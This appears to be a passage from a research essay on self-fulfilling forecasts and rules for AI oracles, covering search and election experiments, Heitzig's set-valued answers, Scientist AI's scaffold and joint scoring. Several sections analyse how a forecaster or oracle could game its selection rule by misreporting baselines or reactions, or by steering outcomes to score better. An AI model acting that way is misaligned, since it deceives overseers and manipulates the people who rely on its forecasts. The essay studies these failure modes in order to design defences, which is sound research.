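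Online platforms provide cases for measuring influence that newspapers lack. Hardt and colleagues defined performative power as the largest average change a firm could cause in its participants, and designed it to be measurable without a model of the market. Because performative power depends on the firm's most disruptive option, an experiment on any single option gives a lower bound on it.

In search advertising, for example, an earlier study estimated that moving an advertisement from second place to first raised clicks by 0.0048 per display, or 21%. That is a large effect for an advertiser, but the absolute change is small enough that an experiment would need about 17,000 displays in each group to detect it reliably.

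In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to measure the effect of ordinary search results. Each time one of their 85 participants searched on Google or Bing, the extension either left the results page alone or rearranged it at random before it appeared. The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024. After discarding each person's first four days and some unreliable records, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

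Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 points. On pages with shopping boxes, the combination of a one-place drop and added advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

The study also comes close to showing several self-fulfilling forecasts outside the lab. If we read a ranking as a forecast that people will click the first result most, that forecast came true on average for every ranking the researchers tried. Google's ranking still seemed to reflect relevance better than the others, because its usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

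These figures compare each arrangement with Google's own ranking, so they don't measure whatever influence that ranking already has. A search page has to list results in some order, and it has no obvious equivalent of publishing no forecast. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't store the searches or the sites people visited, so they could not measure whether the lost clicks changed what anyone bought or believed.

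The experiment assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect behaviour in another. That is plausible for small changes that users don't notice, but it would be a poor assumption for a bank run, where each depositor watches the others.

Measuring one firm's influence at a time can also understate the influence several firms have together. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, many firms share a market equally and each has little power, but if they all act together they have as much power as a monopoly. Suppose each of twenty newspapers alone would raise the chance of a run from 30% to 31%, and all twenty together would raise it to 50%. Detecting one newspaper's effect would take about 33,000 cases in each group, while detecting the combined effect would take fewer than a hundred in each.

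### Election forecasts and turnout

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether a published probability changes behaviour. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds of a simulated election. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen probability of victory and a projected share of the vote.

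People voted less as the probability moved away from even odds. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) at 20 points from even, and by 6.9 at 40 points. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

In a separate survey of 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described the same hypothetical race either as an expected 55% of the vote or as an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and those who saw the probability expected 64.6%. But about 93% in both groups said they would vote. If the researchers had relied on stated intentions, they would have found little sign of the effect that appeared in the game.

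Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. Suppose 510 of 1,000 citizens favour the leading candidate and 60% of each side would normally vote, so the leader would win 306 to 294. If a forecast lowers turnout by 6.9 points on both sides, the leader still wins, 271 to 260. If it lowers turnout only among the leader's supporters, the leader loses, 271 to 294. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence in the game that the leading team's players reacted more strongly than the others. They suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences, but the experiment doesn't test this.

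A game with $1 at stake is also a weak guide to the size of the effect in a real election. Westwood and colleagues cite an earlier natural experiment in France's overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about who has won, so a forecast published weeks earlier would probably have less effect.

Markets provided some evidence on election night in 2018, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and its live model briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of holding the House of Representatives. Prices on the betting site PredictIt then rose above even odds, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought this was unlikely to be chance, because little else was happening at the time. But it was a single event, and traders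 could see the same partial counts behind the error.

Betting odds may also affect whether people accept an election result. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) covers a survey in which over a third of likely voters said they would trust a result less if it contradicted the odds on prediction markets. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, but if their predictions are right, an experiment that recorded only turnout and votes would miss this effect.

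### Relying on the forecaster's own estimates

For a single troubled bank, the newspaper will usually have to ask the forecaster for f(p) and b. Those numbers determine which forecast the rule selects, so the rule depends on the forecaster it is supposed to constrain.

If a forecaster reports a baseline of 36% when the true figure is 30%, the newspaper publishes 60% instead of 10%. The 60% forecast then comes true, so checking the accuracy of published forecasts would never expose the false baseline.

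Auditors could compare the reported baselines with what happened when the newspaper withheld its forecasts. With 100 withheld forecasts for similar banks, they would catch a consistent six-point bias only about a quarter of the time. They would need nearly 500 to catch it 80% of the time. If the forecaster biased only one estimate in twenty, the average bias would be 0.3 points, and detecting it would take more than 180,000 withheld forecasts.

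The auditors could do better by concentrating on cases where a small change in the baseline would change the selected forecast, since a dishonest forecaster gains nothing from biasing the baseline in other cases. If the auditors looked only at banks with a reported baseline just above 35%, a few hundred withheld forecasts might again be enough, although it could take a long time to find that many such banks.

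Even an honest forecaster can misjudge how much its forecasts influence events. If it learned from records in which weak banks always received high forecasts, it may attribute the effect of weak reserves to the forecast, or the reverse. A second model trained on the same records would probably repeat the error, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right. To separate the two effects, the forecaster would need training data that includes cases where the newspaper withheld the forecast or varied it at random.

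Random withholding also lets the newspaper reward honest baseline estimates, as in the erasure design, but it doesn't test the estimates for rejected forecasts. To test those, the newspaper could occasionally publish a forecast picked at random from a fixed list, then score the forecaster's secret estimate of what would follow. The estimate could not affect the outcome, because nobody would read it and it would not influence which forecast was picked. But the newspaper would sometimes have to publish a forecast it believed to be wrong.

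## How does it compare with other rules for choosing a forecast?

The minimal-influence rule depends on a baseline that is hard to estimate and check. Other rules need less or different information, and often select a different forecast for the same bank.

### Results for the bank run

Suppose the chance of a run is 40% without a forecast, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The table shows what the newspaper would publish under six rules. The two set-valued rules come from Heitzig, and their results assume that readers never react more strongly to a range than to some single figure within it.

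| Rule | Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Change from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal influence | 60% | 60% | up 20 points |
| Forecast the erased world | 40% | 35.5% | down 4.5 points |
| Repeated updating from the baseline | 10% | 10% | down 30 points |
| Lowest predicted harm | 10% | 10% | down 30 points |
| Heitzig's interval rule | 10% to 40% | 10% to 35.5% | down 4.5 to 30 points |
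| Heitzig's even-handed rule | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% | down 30 to up 50 points |

Armstrong's design forecasts what would happen if the forecast were erased before anyone read it. This disturbs the outcome least, but the forecast is wrong once people read it. Among rules that give a single accurate forecast, minimal influence has the least effect. It is also the only rule in the table that is certain to make a run more likely.

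With a baseline of 70%, minimal influence looks better. It still selects 60%, but that forecast now makes a run less likely. Repeated updating leads to 90%, and the interval rule gives 70% to 90%. Choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm ignores the baseline, much as McCallum's criterion ignores what people currently expect.

### Leaving the choice to a process

Repeated updating is not designed to reach any particular forecast. Starting from 40%, it takes eight revisions to get within one percentage point of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained this way could be safer, because its predictions end up honest and it does not choose among accurate forecasts to further any goal. They prove a similar result for prediction markets, whose forecasts are close to self-consistent if each trader is small.

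But whoever sets the first figure can often choose the last one, because the process ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

Rubi and Johannes describe another way for an oracle to avoid choosing, which is to ignore the effects of its prediction when deciding what to predict. They call such an oracle consequence-blind. An oracle that forecasts an imagined world is not necessarily consequence-blind. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may still give the answer that will impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle predicting a world where nobody reads its answer could still choose the answer for its effect in the real world.

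A consequence-blind oracle can also predict the real world. It might know that a newspaper's AI system is about to publish a forecast without realising that it is that system. To predict the run, it would have to model a copy of itself, which would model another copy, and so on. It could arrive at any of the three accurate forecasts, and nobody would know in advance which one. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying, but think such an oracle may be safer than one that picks a forecast to achieve something.

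The oracle could stop the regress by assuming that readers will see a simpler forecaster's figure instead of its own, as in the base-rate baseline. This gives a single answer, but it is usually somewhat wrong. If the simpler figure is 50%, the oracle publishes 47.6%, and the chance of a run becomes 44.6%. Rubi and Johannes think the ideal oracle for safety would be one that ignores all effects of its predictions, but they think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to train one.

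### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig tries to remove the oracle's choice among consistent answers. He does not try to reduce the forecast's influence, because people consult an oracle so that its answer will affect what they do. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, which may contain one number or many. The reaction function now gives f(C), the chance of the event after the oracle reports the set C. The empty set, ∅, stands for refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

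One test requires the resulting chance to fall inside the reported set. In the bank example, "exactly 10%" and "exactly 90%" both pass but have no number in common, so there is no single smallest passing set and the oracle would have to choose between them. The test also doesn't account for readers who narrow the set down and act on part of it.

Heitzig's stricter test, strong self-consistency, requires that

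C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is any part of C that a reader might take as the answer, including all of C or none of it. Every such reading must produce a probability in C, and each probability in C must come from at least one reading.

A set like this always exists. Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set allows every reading that a smaller one does. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, an operation with this property leaves at least one set unchanged, and one such set lies inside all the others. That set, called the least fixed point, is the oracle's answer. If publishing has no effect, the answer contains only the ordinary forecast.

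This existence proof, unlike the older ones, does not require f to be continuous. In Perdomo's example, no single forecast is accurate. With a baseline of 40% and the table's assumption about ranges, the smallest self-consistent interval in that example is 40% to 51%.

### The startup example

In Heitzig's startup example, the baseline is 40%, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The oracle can build its answer by starting with nothing and repeatedly adding whatever its current answer could lead to.

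1. The empty answer leads to a 40% chance, so 40% goes in.
2. A founder who reads "40%" has about a 31% chance, so 31% goes in.
3. Reading "31%" leads to about 23%, and reading "31% or 40%" leads to about 27%, so both go in.

This continues without end, and the oracle must also include any limit the numbers approach. The resulting set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, even though both would be accurate, because a founder who starts from 40% drifts down towards 10% and never reaches them.

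Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version, whose starting set contains the baseline and every accurate single forecast. For the startup, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision about whether to say as little as possible or to treat all self-fulfilling forecasts alike.

A simpler way to avoid choosing would be to report the full range of chances that any answer could produce, which for the bank is about 8% to 95%. Heitzig rejects this because the range is almost useless and still too wide. If readers picked a figure from it and acted on that figure, the chance of a run would always be between about 9% and 93%.

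### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A block with scattered points attached is awkward to publish. If the oracle may report only intervals, the answer becomes much simpler under two conditions. The first is that the reaction to single forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. The second, which Heitzig calls the no-overshoot condition, is that announcing a range never produces a chance outside those that the single figures in it would produce. Depositors could violate this second condition if they took a vague forecast as a sign that the bank was hiding something.

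Under these conditions, Heitzig proves that the answer is the range between the baseline and the forecast that repeated updating from the baseline would reach. For the bank with a baseline of 40%, this range is 10% to 40%. The reaction function dips very slightly for forecasts below 1%, but this doesn't affect the result here because the function rises throughout the range from 10% to 40%.

This range stays correct however readers narrow it. The chance of a run is 35.5% if they settle on 40%, 19.9% if they settle on 25%, and 40% if they ignore the newspaper. No reading produces a chance between 35.5% and 40%, and the range includes those values only because an interval cannot have gaps.

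If depositors react to the range's midpoint, 25%, the range lowers the chance of a run by 20.1 percentage points. The minimal-influence forecast of 60% raises it by 20 points, so the two rules have almost the same influence in opposite directions. Most depositors would prefer the range.

A range is less useful to readers who need a single number. A lender who would refuse the bank credit if the risk were above 25% can't decide from a range of 10% to 40%, because 25% falls inside it. Publishing the even-handed range of 10% to 90% is little more informative than the newspaper saying it doesn't know.

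The construction also works for events with several outcomes, where the answer is a region of possible distributions instead of an interval. Heitzig shows that a computer can approximate convex regions in finitely many steps, always rounding outwards so that the answer never looks more precise than it is.

### Objections to choosing the nearest equilibrium

Heitzig considers a variant of his rule that resembles minimal influence. It would report the range from the baseline to the nearest stable self-consistent forecast, whether or not repeated updating leads there. For the bank, the variant differs from his rule when the baseline is between 50% and 60%. With a baseline of 55%, the nearest stable forecast is 90%, but repeated updating leads to 10%. He rejects the variant for four reasons, three of which are also relevant to minimal influence.

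Announcing the range can make it wrong. If a reader sees "55% to 90%" and settles on 55%, the chance of a run becomes 53.8%, which is outside the range. The minimal-influence rule avoids this problem because it is limited to forecasts that are accurate once published.

The variant also selects an endpoint that readers would never reach by themselves. The same is true of minimal influence, since revising a forecast of 40% never leads to 60%. How much this matters depends on whether anyone keeps revising the forecast. A newspaper that publishes once and gets 60% exactly right doesn't need a process that leads there. The problem is more serious if the newspaper publishes daily or if rivals correct its small errors.

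Heitzig's complaint about arbitrary midpoints applies fully to minimal influence, whose forecast jumps when the baseline passes 35% or 75%. His own rule's forecast also jumps, from "10% to 59%" to "61% to 90%", when the baseline passes 60%. But that jump reflects a real difference, because forecasts below 60% drift down and forecasts above it drift up.

His remaining objection is that choosing the nearest forecast optimises some outside objective, which brings back the discretion he wants to remove. Minimal influence does optimise such an objective, a distance that developers have chosen. The force of his objection depends on whether an objective written down in advance leaves the oracle any discretion.

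### Is every selection rule a lever?

Heitzig warns that any rule an oracle uses to pick an answer "is a lever it could learn to pull". This is convincing if the oracle can shape the rule, but less so if developers fix the rule before any question arrives and separate code applies it. Once the reaction function, baseline and distance are settled, minimal influence gives one answer except in a tie, and the oracle cannot change it.

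Heitzig defends his own rule in the same way. He calls it agency-neutral because a rule fixed in advance determines the answer, leaving the oracle nothing to select. If that defence works for his rule, it should also work for minimal influence.

The defence fails for both rules if the oracle supplies the inputs. Suppose the true baseline is 40%. Under minimal influence, the oracle could get the newspaper to publish 10% just by reporting a baseline below 35%. Under Heitzig's rule, it would have to report more than 60% to move the answer to the upper range, and smaller misstatements would shift only one end of the interval, so his rule is harder to manipulate in this case. His rule is easier to manipulate if the true baseline is 59%, because overstating it by two points changes the answer from "10% to 59%" to "61% to 90%", while minimal influence selects 60% either way.

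An oracle can also manipulate rules that do not use a baseline. Suppose it falsely claims that any forecast below 60% would alarm depositors and raise the chance of a bank run to 60%. Then 60% appears to be the lowest accurate forecast, so a newspaper that wants the least predicted harm publishes it, and it comes true. Because the newspaper never publishes a lower figure, the oracle's claim is never tested.

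Heitzig's rule requires more of these estimates than the others because it depends on how readers react to ranges as well as to single figures. Developers have fewer decisions to make under it, though. They must choose the form of the answer and whether to be even-handed, while minimal influence also requires them to choose a distance and a list of watched variables.

### How Scientist AI handles the choice

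Bengio and colleagues call their design Scientist AI, and they call the separate code that decides what to publish the scaffold.

The predictor treats its published output as an intervention, as if someone had set the figure from outside. Suppose a fifth of banks have thin reserves, and publishing 90% would make a run 50% likely at those banks and 25% likely at the others. Suppose also that the newspaper has previously published 90% only for banks with thin reserves. A predictor that treated publication as evidence would infer that this bank has thin reserves and put the chance of a run at 50%. A predictor that treats publication as an intervention keeps its one-in-five estimate for thin reserves and puts the chance of a run at 30%.

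Each question of the form "what if the newspaper publishes this figure?" then has one answer, so the scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts instead of the predictor. The scaffold searches for a figure q that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing q. If there is no such figure, it can publish one that comes close.

This predictor is disinterested rather than consequence-blind. It can forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards it for those effects. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the design, explains the danger with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and is asked to predict a match. The player could make sure of being right by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. A disinterested predictor might understand that this would work, but it would have no reason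 to do it.

Bengio and colleagues try to express this disinterest as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should not change how the predictor behaves. They test the idea on a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. If the predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual chance, so the predictor could steer the marker. The symmetry rules out pulling the marker towards a point on only one side, because the predictor would also have to pull it equally towards the mirror-image point.

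But the symmetry allows the predictor to pull the marker towards the centre, which minimal influence would rule out. If each step would be a fair coin toss without a forecast, a predictor following the minimal-influence rule publishes 50% every time, and the marker keeps moving at random.

### The harm check

The scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues list several acceptable ones, including calibration on fixed data, how nearly a forecast satisfies the consistency condition, and a lower predicted chance of harm. For its check on excess harm, the scaffold compares a set threshold with

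max(0, log-odds of harm if published − log-odds of harm if withheld).

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a set of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold releases no prediction.

If a bank run counts as the harm and its baseline probability is 40%, publishing a forecast of 60% scores 0.81 and publishing 90% scores 2.60. Publishing 10% scores zero because it makes a run less likely.

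If the newspaper combines the harm check with minimal influence, the order affects what it publishes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the newspaper first selects the minimal-influence forecast, 60%, the check blocks it and nothing is published. If it first applies the check to all three forecasts, only 10% survives, and it publishes that. Checking first seems better, since a harmless and accurate forecast was available.

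Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option. They also acknowledge that forecasts that each pass the check may together have a large effect, as the tram forecasts did. They suggest, as one remedy, a fixed risk budget that each release uses part of.

### Would minimal influence qualify as a criterion?

Minimal influence could meet the requirement that criteria be explicit and audited, because developers can write down the baseline, the distance measure and the watched variables in advance, and auditors can repeat the calculation. Bengio and colleagues do not include influence among their criteria, but they present those criteria as examples.

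However, developers could use it only in the scaffold. Penalising the predictor itself for having too much influence would mean training it based on the consequences of its answers, which the design forbids even when the aim is to reduce that influence.

The criterion can also conflict with the preference for less harm, as it does in the bank example. It is more useful in an election, where designers could not reasonably count either candidate's victory as a harm.

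Choosing a forecast by its predicted harm requires a definition of harm, which is hard to specify. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking an oracle to pick whichever forecast is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition of harm that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only what the scaffold releases, not what the predictor learns.

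Heitzig suggests using his own rule as a criterion for the scaffold, though he notes that the scaffold publishes one output and his rule gives a set. He also suggests running the harm check on the upper end of a range of harm estimates. With a baseline of 40%, his range of 10% to 40% would pass any such check, because publishing any figure in it would make a run no more likely than publishing nothing.

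### Joint scoring rules

The rules so far assume that someone can get honest estimates. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes eliciting them by making forecasters compete. A decision-maker asks two or more forecasters what would happen under each available action and then picks an action. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others.

Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster maximises its score by predicting exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them can be expected to die. Asking for separate predictions with and without extra care does not help, because the forecaster can falsely claim that the care would make things worse. The hospital then never gives the care,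 so the claim is never tested.

When forecasters compete, a more predictable outcome raises all their scores equally, so the gains cancel out. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable prediction, the decision-maker chooses the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this.

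Joint scoring does not determine which bank forecast to publish. Two accurate forecasters have a net score of zero whether the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, so they have no preference and the newspaper still needs a rule for choosing. But joint scoring could make the inputs to that rule more trustworthy.

Suppose the newspaper withholds one forecast in a hundred to check baselines, and pays a single forecaster the quadratic score every time. The true baseline is 40%. An honest report leads the newspaper to publish 60%, which earns the forecaster an expected 0.52. Reporting 34% leads it to publish 10%, which earns an expected 0.82. When the newspaper withholds the forecast, the lie lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0072. In a competition, the rival would gain just as much from the easier prediction, so the liar would be left with only the loss from misreporting the baseline.

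Hudson's theorems don't cover this use directly, because they assume that the decision-maker's preferences over outcomes don't depend on what the forecasters say. Under minimal influence, those preferences do depend on it, since the forecasters supply the baseline. The newspaper would also have to keep withholding some forecasts. Under Hudson's main result, forecasters have a strict reason to be honest only about the action the decision-maker takes, so if the newspaper always published, they would have no strict reason to be honest about what would happen if it stayed silent.

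The assumption that the forecasters share the same knowledge also matters. A forecaster that understands panics better than its rival would win more often after the newspaper published 90%, and would again have a reason to steer towards a run. Hudson trained small models in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competition improved their accuracy across all actions, while models trained without it became less accurate overall as they learned to steer the choice. These results held even when the competitors made slightly different predictions, but the competitors were two versions of the same model and had almost the same information.
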